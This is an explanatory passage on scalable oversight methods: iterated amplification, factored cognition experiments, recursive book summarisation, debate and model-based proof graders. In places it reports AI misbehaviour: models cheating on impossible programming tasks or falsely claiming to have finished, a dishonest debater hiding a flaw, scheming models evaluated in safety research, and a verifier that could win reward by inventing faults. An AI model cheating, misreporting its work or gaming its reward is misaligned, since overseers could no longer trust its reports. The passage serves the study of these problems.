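The loop closely resembles expert iteration, the training method behind AlphaZero, which learned to play Go, chess and shogi. In expert iteration, a network suggests moves and a search program uses those suggestions to explore many continuations. The search usually finds a better move than the network's first choice, so the network trains to predict the result of the search, which improves the next search. The search corresponds to Amplify^H(X) in iterated amplification.

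But the search in expert iteration optimises an external objective, such as winning under the rules of Go. Iterated amplification has no external objective. A good answer is whatever H arrives at by combining the subanswers, so the standard is only implicit in H's choices. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) describes expert iteration as reinforcing an existing training signal and iterated amplification as building one from scratch.

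Iterated amplification is useful for questions that involve values as well as facts. To compare two designs for a transit system, a person might ask copies of X about each design's usefulness, cost and risks, and decide how much each of those factors should count. X learns that weighting from the labels, along with the facts, so no one has to write it down as a formula.

It also means that no outside result corrects a mistake in H's method, whereas a Go player with a comparable misunderstanding would lose games. If H forgot the extra application of σ for odd powers, the labels for σ³ would be σ², those for σ⁶ would be σ⁴, and those for σ¹³ would be σ⁸. The label for σ¹³(1) would then be 1 instead of 7. X could learn to reproduce these labels perfectly, and its agreement with Amplify^H(X) would not show that either was right.

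### The experiments

Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five toy tasks. They wrote a program to act as H, with a fixed rule for splitting each kind of question.

| Task | Question | How H splits it | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | What is σᵏ(x), for k below 64? | Apply half the power twice | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined by earlier ones? | Find the values of the two variables in its definition | 6,000 |
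| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all inputs that fit a pattern? | Fill the first gap with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |
| Union find | What is the label of the tree that contains a given point? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one and ask about that | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from one point in a network to another? | Find the first step, then ask for the remaining distance | 24,000 |

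The researchers compared this with training the same kind of model on correct answers. Iterated amplification nearly matched the accuracy of this supervised learning on all five tasks, with modestly more training steps. It needed at most 24,000 calls to H, while supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers. At five minutes each, 24,000 calls would take one person a working year, and tens of millions of answers would take centuries.

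Saving expert time this way requires extra computation. Each label takes between 3 and 10 calls to both X and H′. Since X trains on each pair about ten times, generating the labels takes about as much computation as training on them, which roughly doubles the total per question. The researchers avoided a delay by generating labels on a separate machine while X trained.

Both methods also needed a curriculum, which started with problems of size 8 and increased the size, up to 64, whenever X could predict at least 85% of its training labels. Under amplification, Amplify^H′(X) produced those labels, so this rule needed no correct answers and could in principle work on tasks where none are available.

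The result shows that training can be stable and efficient when a model learns from labels it helped produce. It provides much less evidence about hard real-world tasks, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge. A program did all the splitting, so the experiments don't show whether people can split interesting questions, or whether a model could learn to imitate people's messier splitting. The researchers expect realistic tasks to need many more examples from H. They also chose tasks that a program can solve because they could not have measured accuracy otherwise.

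In their 2019 proposals for research on the method, Evans and colleagues point out another way the toy tasks were simplified. Each task had its own model, and each question split into smaller versions of itself. A question about a transit system, by contrast, would lead to questions about engineering, finance and commuters' habits, and one model would have to answer them all.

### Useful splits and familiar subquestions

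Iterated amplification assumes that people can split any piece of a task into smaller pieces and can handle the smallest pieces themselves. In OpenAI's example of computer network security, a person might split "defend a collection of servers and routers" into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and ways the two might interact. The smallest pieces are questions such as whether one line of a log file looks suspicious.

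The split doesn't have to be efficient, because answers from ten copies of X working with H are still worth learning from if they are only 10% better than those from one copy alone. Christiano and colleagues argue that coordinating copies of a model is easier in some ways than managing a team of people. The copies can work one after another when a task is hard to do in parallel, and they have no careers or conflicting interests.

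However, this requirement must be met at every level. Once H meets questions where splitting no longer helps, Amplify^H(X) is no better than X and training stops making progress. Hubinger (2020) suggests in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* that this could happen, for example, if some problems depend on a flash of insight that no group of people passing questions to one another can reproduce.

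Hubinger describes the theoretical end point of the method as an enormous tree of people who consult one another, known as HCH (for "humans consulting HCH"). Reaching it would take unlimited data, computing and model size. Even then, the answers would only be as good as the way the people work. If all of them overlooked flood risk when assessing transit designs, enlarging the tree would not correct the omission.

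The training questions also have to include the subquestions that H will ask, not just the questions a developer cares about, because X can't be expected to answer kinds of questions it never trained on. The proportions matter too. If a developer wanted X to compute the 2nd through 63rd powers of a permutation and picked powers uniformly at random, about 52% of the training questions would concern the 32nd power or higher, and only about 3% would concern squares and cubes, on which all the others depend. Christiano and colleagues instead picked the size range first, so that 20% of questions came from each of the ranges 2–3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31 and 32–63.

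That was simple because H's rule determined every subquestion in advance. In a realistic project, the developer would start with the questions of interest, see what subquestions people ask while answering them, then see what people ask while answering those subquestions. A rare but important subquestion could easily be missing from the training data, and X would probably still answer it.

### How errors grow from level to level

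Even when H splits every question correctly, X's mistakes can compound. Suppose that mistakes are independent and that a label is right exactly when both of its subanswers from the level below are right. If X is right 99% of the time at one level, labels at the next level are right 0.99² = 98.0% of the time. After n levels, the accuracy is 0.99 raised to the power 2ⁿ.

| Level | X copies its labels perfectly | X adds 1% new errors at each level |
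|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 1 | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| 2 | 96.1% | 93.2% |
| 3 | 92.3% | 86.0% |
| 4 | 85.1% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 72.5% | 53.1% |
| 6 | 52.6% | 27.9% |

To keep 99% accuracy at level 6, X could make only about one mistake in 6,400 answers at level 0 (about 99.984% accuracy), even if it copied every label perfectly after that.

The toy experiments avoided this collapse because X kept improving on the easier levels. Squares and cubes need only lookups, so Amplify^H′(X) soon answered them almost perfectly, whatever X did. X could then learn them almost perfectly too, which made the labels for fourth to seventh powers reliable, and the same process repeated for higher powers. Training also replaced each pair after about ten uses, so wrong labels from early on didn't stay in the data. X remained less accurate than Amplify^H′(X) at each level, but the gap was small enough for training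 to work.

Some ways of splitting a question also catch errors. To find a distance in the shortest-path task, H asks X for the first step of the route, then looks up whether that point is next to the starting point. If it isn't, H returns a question mark instead of a distance. To choose the first step, H compares two candidates and rejects any that isn't next to the starting point. If both are, H uses X's distance estimates to choose between them. These lookups can catch impossible steps, but they can't catch a possible step that leads to a longer route.

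In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) studied how errors grow in a related loop. They trained small models on easy problems with correct labels, had them label slightly harder problems, trained them on those labels and repeated the process. The loop relied on a model often being right about problems slightly harder than the ones it had seen, rather than on splitting questions into easier ones.

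For addition with the digits written in reverse order, this took a model from 16-digit numbers to 100-digit ones with almost no errors. For multiplication, the model began with numbers of up to five digits and wrote out its intermediate steps, but after seven rounds it got only 13.7% of six-digit by six-digit problems right. Lee and colleagues call this kind of failure an "error avalanche", in which wrong labels make the next model worse, and that model then produces more wrong labels.

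They stopped the avalanche with two filters that didn't require knowing the correct answers. One discarded answers much shorter than the longest in the batch, since wrong answers often left out a step. The other kept an answer only if at least four of five separately trained models agreed on it. With both filters, accuracy became nearly perfect on six-digit problems and, after 31 rounds, on nine-digit ones.

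Voting worked unusually well here. On problems with one five-digit and one six-digit number, the five models were right 31% of the time on average, but 93.3% of the answers that passed the vote were correct. However, the vote eliminated most problems. At least four of the five models had to agree on each correct answer that passed, so with an average accuracy of 31%, no more than about 42% of the problems could have passed. A developer who filters labels this way will have few labels for the problems that the models find hardest.

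Voting among copies of a single X would achieve much less, because the copies would tend to repeat the same mistake. Lee and colleagues trained their five models from different random starting points, and the models' accuracy varied widely.

The kind of error mattered too. When the researchers deliberately added wrong labels, random numbers did less damage than answers with digits dropped or changed by one, which are mistakes the models tended to make themselves. Models could tolerate a surprising number of wrong labels, especially after many rounds, but their accuracy on the problems they had mislabelled fell with further training. Unlike Christiano and colleagues, Lee and colleagues kept the labels from earlier rounds, so the models went on learning from their old mistakes.

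### When one pass can't replace many

Distillation can fail even if every label is correct. In an example from Evans and colleagues, a model that can already add large numbers learns single-digit products, multiplication by 10, and how to split larger problems, as in 8 × 17 = 8 × 10 + 8 × 7. It could then solve 384 × 19 correctly by splitting it into many small steps. Iterated amplification would next train the model to give that answer in one step, which it might fail to learn.

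All the earlier assumptions hold in this example. The splits are exact, people can teach them easily, and developers can generate as many subquestions as they like. But a small, simple neural network can't learn to multiply large numbers in one pass, even from correct answers. Training on its own answers would generally make the task even harder.

Evans and colleagues argue that a more powerful network would not remove the problem in general. If each question splits into two, 20 levels of splitting produce over a million questions at the bottom. One pass through a network does a limited amount of computation, so it can't always reproduce the result of such a tree, though it may approximate it well. AlphaZero's network, for example, compresses a huge amount of search into a strong first guess, although it doesn't play Go perfectly.

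More recent work suggests that for multiplication itself, how a model is trained can matter as much as its size. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer (the kind of network behind today's language models) to multiply two four-digit numbers. The model got less than 1% right when it had only questions and answers to learn from, and so did a much deeper version. It learned the digits at both ends of the answer but never those in the middle, which are harder because they depend on many pairs of digits. The fourth digit from the right, for example, depends on ten products and their carries.

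The same small network reached 100% when researchers started with training examples that included the written steps, then removed a few steps at a time until only the question and answer remained. The network was evidently large enough for the task, but it never learned the solution through ordinary training. Adding a second training target, the running sum needed for each digit, also solved the problem.

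This is relevant to iterated amplification because X trains on pairs that contain only a question and a final answer, the format that failed here. The system produces subanswers when it makes each label, so a developer could include them early in training and phase them out later. That might fix some cases of failed distillation. It wouldn't help with a tree that is too large for one pass, and four-digit multiplication is a small case that needs only 16 single-digit multiplications.

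Combining subanswers can be a bottleneck as well, so a person who splits questions for a model has to make sure that the answers are easy to put back together. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a network with about 10.6 million parameters that solved none of its multi-digit multiplication problems. For 983 × 43, it split the numbers correctly and computed 900 × 40 as 36,000, but its final answer was 43,992 instead of 42,269. The format required it to sum as many as nine products in a single step. The network could add two numbers almost perfectly, so adding one product at a time would probably have helped.

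If distillation is unreliable, a system can keep the slow process as a backup. Evans and colleagues propose that X answer every question quickly and report its confidence. When confidence is low, the system splits the question and uses the slow process. If the slow process takes ten calls to X and is used for 20% of questions, the system averages 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3 calls per question, compared with 10 if it always used the slow process. The same rule could reduce computation during training, since the slow process adds little on questions that X already answers perfectly.

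The backup works only if X's confidence is calibrated, meaning answers given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. Evans and colleagues cite research showing that neural networks often aren't calibrated unless someone adjusts them. An adjustment made on familiar questions may fail on harder ones, where the backup is most needed. As with routing doubtful labels to people, the system will accept any mistake that X makes confidently.

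### Using the amplified judgement as a reward

In the scheme described so far, X learns to copy answers from Amplify^H(X). This limits X to answers that H and the copies of X could have produced, although they might recognise a better one. Christiano and colleagues therefore suspected that many important applications would use the amplified system as a judge. In that setup, X proposes an answer, H evaluates it with help from copies of X, and a reward model trained on these evaluations supplies the reward for X.

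Leike and colleagues developed a version of this called recursive reward modelling in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). Each agent helps a person judge the work of the next, following the levels of supervision that Leike describes. The helper does a different task from the one it helps to judge. For example, a person training an agent to write a fantasy novel might use assistants that summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop. Most educated people could do any of these jobs, so the person can train the assistants by judging their work directly.

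The method works only if judging an outcome is easier than producing it, and if helping to judge it is a simpler, narrower task than the original. If both conditions hold at every level, each agent can help train a more capable one. Leike and colleagues compare this to a proof by induction: if the first agent does what people want, and each agent can pass this on to the next, then all of them do what people want.

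They also note that the induction could fail if small mistakes by one agent lead to larger mistakes in the next. They leave open whether training can dampen these mistakes, for example by using several agents or training agents to look for errors.

The evaluation also has to cover everything that matters. If the assistants check a novel's plot, grammar, characters and prose but nobody checks its originality, an agent could earn full marks by copying an existing book. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* suggests having one agent propose a list of things to evaluate and another look for omissions. This would help with omissions that the second agent can recognise.

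Using judgements as rewards changes the effect of a judge's mistakes. A model trained to copy answers will repeat a mistake about as often as it appears in the labels, while one trained to maximise a reward will search for whatever scores well. If the judge wrongly approves only 1 in 100 bad answers, but those are easier to produce than good ones, training can make them far more than 1 in 100 of the model's answers.

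A simpler relative of these methods already works with language models. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026), an evaluating model answers questions such as "Is the answer correct?" and "Is the reasoning logically consistent?", and the probability it gives to a positive judgement becomes the reward. The paper reports accuracy comparable to training on correct labels. But the method uses only one level of judging and doesn't build a series of assistants for increasingly hard tasks.

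### Attempts with language models

In a full test with language models, people would split hard questions into easier ones in ordinary language, use the current model's answers to those to produce labels for the hard questions, train the model on those labels, and repeat. Several recent projects use the method's name or some of its parts but differ from the 2018 procedure in important ways.

Deep Cogito states in *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) that it used "Iterated Distillation and Amplification" to build on four models of 70 to 671 billion parameters. According to VentureBeat's *New open source AI company Deep Cogito releases first models*, the model uses extra computing to find better solutions, then learns to reproduce the improved reasoning by itself. The company likens this to the self-play that trained AlphaGo. As described, the loop is closer to expert iteration than to the method of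 Christiano and colleagues, in which a person's way of splitting questions determines what counts as a good answer. The company claims its largest model was among the strongest open models of the time, but this doesn't show how much the loop contributed.

*SAGE-32B* (2026) also describes a "Distillation and Amplification" pipeline. Its training data comes from a larger DeepSeek model that carries out tasks in simulated computer environments. A smaller model can learn a lot from such examples, but the approach needs a stronger model, and iterated amplification is meant for cases where none exists.

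In *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a language model learns to split questions into subquestions without human examples. It earns a reward when its subquestions help another model reach the correct answer. The subquestions then guide the training of a third model. The reward depends on knowing the correct answer, so the first model can only practise on questions that someone has already solved.

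An experiment on addition comes closer to the original loop. As Lee and colleagues describe it, Zhang and Parkes (2023) had a model solve longer additions by writing out the steps, then trained it to give the answers directly, and repeated this with increasingly long numbers, from 6 digits to 24. Writing out the steps was the amplification, and learning to skip them was the distillation. But the steps followed the standard rules of addition, and most hard questions don't come with rules for splitting them.

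## Whether hard questions break into parts people can check

Iterated amplification worked on toy tasks partly because every question in them split cleanly into smaller ones. Many questions that matter to people may not split so well. Researchers have tested this mainly on reading tasks, first with groups of people and then with language models.

In its weak form, the premise is that a person judges a hard question better with answers to some of its subquestions. The stronger version is that a tree of small questions leads to the right answer even if each person working on it sees only a small part of the problem.

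An assistant model that answers a reviewer's questions needs only the weak form, because the reviewer can still look at the whole patch and ignore answers that don't help. A single round of iterated amplification also needs only the weak form, but correctly answering questions far beyond what anyone could answer unaided requires gains at every level, which is the strong form. Debate needs a complete tree to exist for the right answer, although the judge follows only one branch. Someone also has to know how to begin, and *Machine Learning Projects on IDA* (2019) restricts iterated amplification to tasks that people broadly understand and whose easy cases they can reliably solve.

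### People who each see a fragment

Ought, a non-profit research organisation, set out to test the strong form with people instead of models. Ought (2018) calls the idea factored cognition and describes it as splitting the work of answering a difficult question among people who don't know the big picture.

In Ought's early experiments, participants split a task, handed out the parts and combined the results. Any interesting task required a huge tree of subtasks, so Ought added "oracles", participants with full background information and no time limit. They answered the subquestions from which Ought would learn least about whether splitting works.

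In March 2019, Ought switched from producing answers to evaluating them. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) argues that checking an answer is often easier than finding it, as with a sudoku, and that an evaluation can serve directly as a reward for a model. In the new experiments, a judge had to work out what a critic thought of a music album while reading at most 650 characters, too few for the whole review. Two experts had read the whole review. One defended the right answer, and the other tried to trick the judge into accepting a wrong one. The judge could ask up to six questions, and each question started a new round in which a different judge chose between the experts' two replies. Neither expert could fake a quotation, so a dispute could always be traced back to the text.

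The trees again grew too large. In an extreme case, one was still unfinished after two months, with 42 subquestions and 195 assignments for 22 people. Ought then had the experts agree to explore a single branch and concede the rest. It had hoped participants would discover good questioning strategies by playing, but most of the strategies they found applied only to the game. Ought reported that it had not yet shown the method to be reliable.

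*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) used much smaller trees, fixed in advance. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built an argument for the claim out of subclaims, each supported by short quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine the argument. Judges saw one step at a time, either a subclaim with its quotations or the main claim with its subclaims, and estimated how likely the claim was to be true. The method accepted an argument only if every step passed.

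The analysis covered 49 arguments, with seven or eight judgements per step on average. The method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones, for an accuracy of 69%. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance.

These figures overstate the method's accuracy, because Ought chose the rule for combining judgements after seeing the data. The choice mattered a lot because judges often disagreed widely about the same step, and under another reasonable rule accuracy was below 60%. Arguments with quotations but no subclaims scored 65% under their own best rule. The strong form depends most on whether the extra level helps, and the experiment was too small to show this.

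Requiring every step to pass also makes it hard for a true claim to pass. These arguments had 4.2 steps on average. If judges pass a valid step 85% of the time and their errors are independent, a valid argument of that length passes only about half the time (0.85^4.2 ≈ 0.51). A more lenient rule would accept more true claims, but also more false arguments, since these may have only one bad step.

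Most of the false claims that judges accepted had a gap in their supporting argument that was hard to expose with a quotation. In one case, the main claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the world. The subclaims were that the film made political statements about China and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread despite a Chinese ban. He was actually excited about its artistic treatment of history. The second expert could rebut the argument only with quotations, and none exposed the gap between the subclaims and the main claim.

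These results do not refute the strong form. Ought chose a demanding test, in which strangers with little time handled fragments of a text they had never read. Models could build far larger trees at much lower cost. But Ought's own staff wrote the claims, choosing ones that suited a two-level tree and stayed close to what the review said. Participants would probably have done worse on claims that required longer chains of inference.

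### Summarising a book from its summaries

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) split book summarisation into small tasks because ordinary labels were too expensive. A labeller took more than 12 hours to read a book and over an hour to summarise it, which was more than 50 times as long as one of the small tasks took.

A program split each book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens (words or parts of words). A version of GPT-3 summarised each passage, then summarised those summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and so on until one summary remained. Its input could also include summaries of earlier parts of the book. People trained the model on individual tasks by writing summaries or choosing the better of two.

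The researchers tested the system on 40 popular books published in 2020, after the model's training data had been collected. Two people read each book and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6, and just over 15% received a 5. Summaries written by people sometimes received the same scores but were clearly better on average.

This is good evidence for the weak form, since people trained a model to summarise books they had not read. The results gave weaker support to the strong form. Summaries of whole books were rated much lower than the model's work on any individual task, because mistakes from every level added up.

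The labels could not correct these mistakes. Labellers compared each summary only with the text the model had been given, which at the higher levels consisted of other summaries. A faithful summary of a false summary could therefore get the highest rating. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the heroine for her hand. The rest of the chapter shows that he wants to dance, but the model was given only the passage and summarized it as a proposal of marriage. A labeller at the next level would have had no reason to object to a summary that repeated this mistake, because the proposal was in the input.

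Splitting also loses information that is spread thinly, even if no individual summary is bad. Wu and colleagues give the example of small signs of growing love or resentment, each too minor for a chapter summary. Suppose a book contains 30 such signs, and each has a 20% chance of surviving each of four rounds of summarising. The chance that at least one reaches the final summary is 1 − (1 − 0.2⁴)³⁰, or about 5%, although the theme may be central to the book.

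More training on the upper levels did not solve the problem. A model trained on only the first small part of the tree did about as well as one trained on the whole tree, and the last full-tree model was worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues could not explain the decline, but they found that labellers agreed less when the summaries they worked from were incoherent. Mistakes at lower levels may therefore also have made the labels at higher levels less reliable.

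"Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback" reports that labellers would ideally have consulted the original text when a summary was confusing, but its models could read only 2,048 tokens at a time. Current models can read a whole novel, which makes it easier for an assistant to find the relevant passage. A labeller who wants to know what every summary left out still has to read the book.

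### Questions about scientific papers

Ought later built Elicit, a research assistant that answers questions about academic papers. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes how its developers improved the way it split questions. They began with a simple version that picked the most relevant paragraph and answered from it. They ran it on papers with known answers, checked the recorded intermediate results to find which step had failed, then split that step further or rewrote it.

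| Task | Test items | Simple version | Best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| How well did participants keep to the treatment? | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Questions about language-processing papers | 100 | 38% | 69% |

Most of the improvement came from finding the right passages. On the question of how well participants kept to the treatment, the simple version wrongly answered "not mentioned" 51 times, and each time it had picked a paragraph that didn't contain the answer. When the researchers supplied the right passages, the same answering step scored 77%. These gains are real, but they provide little evidence about whether difficult reasoning can be split.

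Some of the scores are also less impressive than they look. A search for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" scored 94% on the first question but only 10% on the second. For 79 of the 135 items in the third row, the paper did not contain the information, so a program that always answered "not mentioned" would have scored about 59%, higher than the simple version did.

A split that makes sense to people is not always one that a model can use. One of the splits copied how the researchers read a paper. It listed the groups in the trial, described each one and asked whether any looked like a placebo group. This added almost nothing, because whenever it found a likely placebo group, a later step decided that participants might have known which group they were in. Nearly all of the improvement on the first question came from asking the model about every paragraph, to see whether there was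 a placebo, and combining the answers.

The developers also had an answer key throughout. The record of intermediate steps helped them find out why an answer was wrong, but they relied on the key to know which answers to investigate.

### More recent results with language models

Even if every subanswer is right, a model may combine them wrongly. Reppert and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Press and colleagues that models got about 40% of compound questions wrong after answering all the subquestions correctly.

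Splitting works best when there is an exact rule for it. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson and colleagues used language models to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to a model chose a single move, and several calls voted on it. The system made every move correctly. With an error rate of one in a million and no way to correct mistakes, it would have had only a 35% chance of finishing. This is the most successful example of the strong form, but the puzzle has a known method, and each move needs only the current state of the board.

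Results on less orderly questions are mixed. Zhang and colleagues analysed when a person can rely on small checks of a model's claim. They also ran simulations in which one model questioned another about its answers to difficult science and exam questions. For some pairs of models but not others, the answers that the answering model did not revise were more accurate than the rest. In their theory, splitting a task spreads the reviewer's effort over more checks, so it helps only if each check is enough easier than the original task to make up for that.

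A tree may also contain a task that can't be done, and a model may not admit it. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites developers' tests on impossible programming tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Someone who sees only the reported result could easily build on a false one.

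### Knowledge that people can't put into pieces

Some knowledge may be tacit, meaning that people have it but can't fully put it into words, or holistic, meaning that it depends on the whole rather than on any one part. A paragraph from one review in Ought's experiment described a film's heroine dealing with a racist at work, getting stuck in traffic and having a stranger spoil the plot of her book. The paragraph as a whole is positive about the film, but no single sentence conveys much about the film's quality, so a judge who sees one quotation at a time has little chance of noticing that the paragraph is positive.

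Ought expected larger trees to leave room for such nuances. A more general reply is that all thinking is split up in this way. Someone who works on a problem for years still has one thought at a time, and each thought uses only part of what came before.

This reply is only partly convincing. A person's memory also preserves impressions they have never put into words, while people in a tree can pass on only what they write down. A doctor may sense that something is wrong with a patient without being able to say which observation prompted the feeling, so a colleague who receives only the notes can't reproduce it. The best compromise is probably to show each person as much of the original as they can take in and split only the rest. That relies less on the strong form, but it doesn't help with material that no one can take in as a whole.

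### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

An argument can divide cleanly into parts and still be impossible to check. Suppose N is a 600-digit number that is the product of two large primes that nobody knows. A dishonest debater claims that N is prime. It divides the numbers from 2 to √N into 1,000 blocks and makes a separate claim for each block that no number in it divides N. If all 1,000 claims were true, N would be prime. But only 999 are true, and the other is false because its block contains the smaller of the two primes.

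An honest opponent can run a quick test that shows N isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. To win the debate, it has to point to the false claim. It has a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing the right block, and then faces the same problem when the other debater divides that block into smaller ones. Insisting that there must be a mistake somewhere isn't enough either, because the 1,000 claims would look identical if N were prime, and a dishonest opponent could then make the same objection to a valid argument.

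Barnes and Christiano described this problem in 2020 and called such arguments obfuscated. The dishonest debater doesn't need to know where the flaw is, so cross-examining it won't help. In this example, the judge too could settle the matter by running the quick test, but most questions outside mathematics have no such test.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One model, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. Another, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true, without having to find the flaw. The prover can then challenge an estimate as too high or too low, and the debate moves to that subclaim. This repeats until the debate reaches a subclaim that a person can judge.

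In the example, the estimator can give each block a 99.9% chance of containing no factor. The prover doesn't know where the factor is either, so it can't show that any particular estimate is wrong. Across a thousand blocks, the 0.1% risks add up to one expected factor, so the estimates don't establish that N is prime, and the prover's ignorance now counts against its argument.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras prove that, under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses. The main assumption is that the honest debater's argument is stable, meaning that slightly changing the probabilities of its subclaims barely changes the conclusion. The argument about blocks is unstable, because lowering each probability from 100% to 99.9% makes the conclusion uncertain. Even if N really were prime, an honest prover would therefore fail with this argument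 and need to find a stable one. It is unclear how many important questions have stable arguments. The result also requires that training leads both models to debate well and that people judge the smallest claims correctly.

### Subquestions on which experts disagree

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that people will always judge the smallest claims correctly. One of those colleagues, Irving, helped propose both debate and its prover-estimator version.

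Under one plan, AI agents would do much of the research into whether the next model is safe to release. Their research would lead to an overall estimate of how likely that model is to be scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden goal. One subquestion might be how much researchers can learn about the new model from an experiment on a different model that was deliberately trained to misbehave. Experts could disagree about this, and if the judge overestimates the experiment's relevance, every assessment that relies on it may be wrong. Splitting the question further may only produce more questions that require judgement, such as how similar the two models are.

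Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that science has always depended on disputed judgements and has still made progress. They give the example of the aether, a medium that physicists once thought carried light. Later experiments and a better theory corrected that mistake. But a developer that wrongly judges a dangerous model to be safe may discover the mistake only after releasing it, when it could be too late to correct.

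They accept that splitting a question is still useful as long as people can judge each subquestion more reliably than the original. They leave open how often this is true in safety research. If it usually is, splitting questions will produce better labels, although some subanswers will still be wrong.

### Subanswers that are wrong together

Combining subanswers can produce false confidence even if each one is reasonable. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide some evidence that a new model isn't scheming. If all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, they may all be wrong for the same reason.

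Suppose a model initially seems as likely to be scheming as not. If the theory is right, a study has an 80% chance of a reassuring result for a safe model and a 40% chance for a scheming one. Each reassuring result would then double the odds that the model is safe. Ten independent ones would raise those odds to 1,024 to 1, reducing the probability of scheming to about 0.1%.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case a study is reassuring 80% of the time for either kind of model. The probability of ten reassuring results is 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7%, if the model is safe. If it is scheming, the probability is 0.9 × 0.4¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.8¹⁰, or 1.08%. The results are now only about 10 times as likely from a safe model as from a scheming one, and the probability of scheming is about 9%, roughly 90 times the earlier figure. More papers based on the same theory would barely reduce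 this probability, just as adding voters doesn't help when they all make the same mistakes.

A shared theory is fairly easy to notice, but other links between papers may be hidden, especially if copies of one model wrote them all. Bowkis and colleagues also point out that results can be linked as a group even when no two of them are linked, so comparing papers in pairs isn't enough.

They argue that existing methods of splitting questions, including debate and iterated amplification, have no satisfactory way to combine uncertain subanswers that are linked like this. Relying on a few key papers would make the links easier to track, but it would require trusting someone to choose the right ones. They suggest borrowing from safety-critical engineering, where researchers have proposed using a network of probabilities to map how pieces of evidence depend on one another. This would help with known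 links, but the map would omit any shared assumption that nobody has noticed.

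## Labels produced by models: trained verifiers and internal consistency

In most of the methods described so far, a person judges the answer or decides how to split the question. Developers can also have a model judge the answer, while people only write the instructions, label a small set of examples or check a sample of the results. This makes labels cheap enough for developers to reward millions of attempts at tasks that have no answer key.

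### From written principles to rubrics

In 2022, Anthropic published Constitutional AI, a method that used a model instead of people to label answers for harmlessness. Researchers wrote a list of principles in ordinary language. A model criticised and rewrote its own answers to fit the principles, then trained on the rewritten versions. A model then compared pairs of answers and chose the one that better followed a principle, and a reward model learned from those choices. People still labelled answers for helpfulness. If the model misunderstood a principle, it could give the wrong harmlessness label to every answer the principle applied to.

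A broad principle leaves a lot to the model's interpretation. By 2025, many automatic graders used rubrics, which list specific criteria and often assign points to each. For example, the marking scheme for one problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad awards a point for finding a formula for each digit of a number.

In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested how well models apply such schemes. They took correct solutions to the six problems from that olympiad and inserted errors that should each lower the mark by a known number of points, which gave them 48 solutions to grade from 0 to 7. Two human graders gave the same mark 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85% of the time. None of the 20 models tested agreed with the human marks as closely as the two graders agreed with each other.

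Another grader has much better reported results, but they don't show how accurately it grades a single proof. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that its automatic grades for 14 models had a correlation of 0.96 with experts' grades on easier proof problems and 0.93 on harder ones. These figures compare each model's average grade, and averaging hides random mistakes. If the grader is typically off by 2 points on a single proof, and its mistakes are independent, its average over 30 proofs will typically be off by only 2/√30, or about 0.4 points. That is accurate enough to rank models, but a training reward usually depends on the grade for a single proof. The paper recommends using the grader alongside human checks when individual grades matter.

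### A verifier that could invent faults

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained a model to grade proofs without a reference solution. The proofs were in ordinary mathematical prose, which a program such as Lean can't check. The researchers collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model write and revise proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a random sample. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound proof with minor errors or missing details scored 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or gap scored 0.

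The researchers then trained a verifier, a model that scores answers. It first wrote an analysis listing any faults, then gave its own score. If the analysis had the right format, the reward was

reward = 1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

This reward depends only on the score. Suppose a proof divides by zero in step 6, so the expert gives it 0. A verifier that misses the division but marks step 2 as wrong, when it is correct, can also give the proof 0 and receive the full reward.

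The researchers addressed this with a meta-verifier, a second model that checks the verifier's stated reasons. Experts scored a set of the verifier's analyses as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the meta-verifier learned to predict those scores. The researchers then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. If the meta-verifier detects that the complaint about step 2 is false and scores the analysis 0, the verifier gets no reward for its lucky guess.

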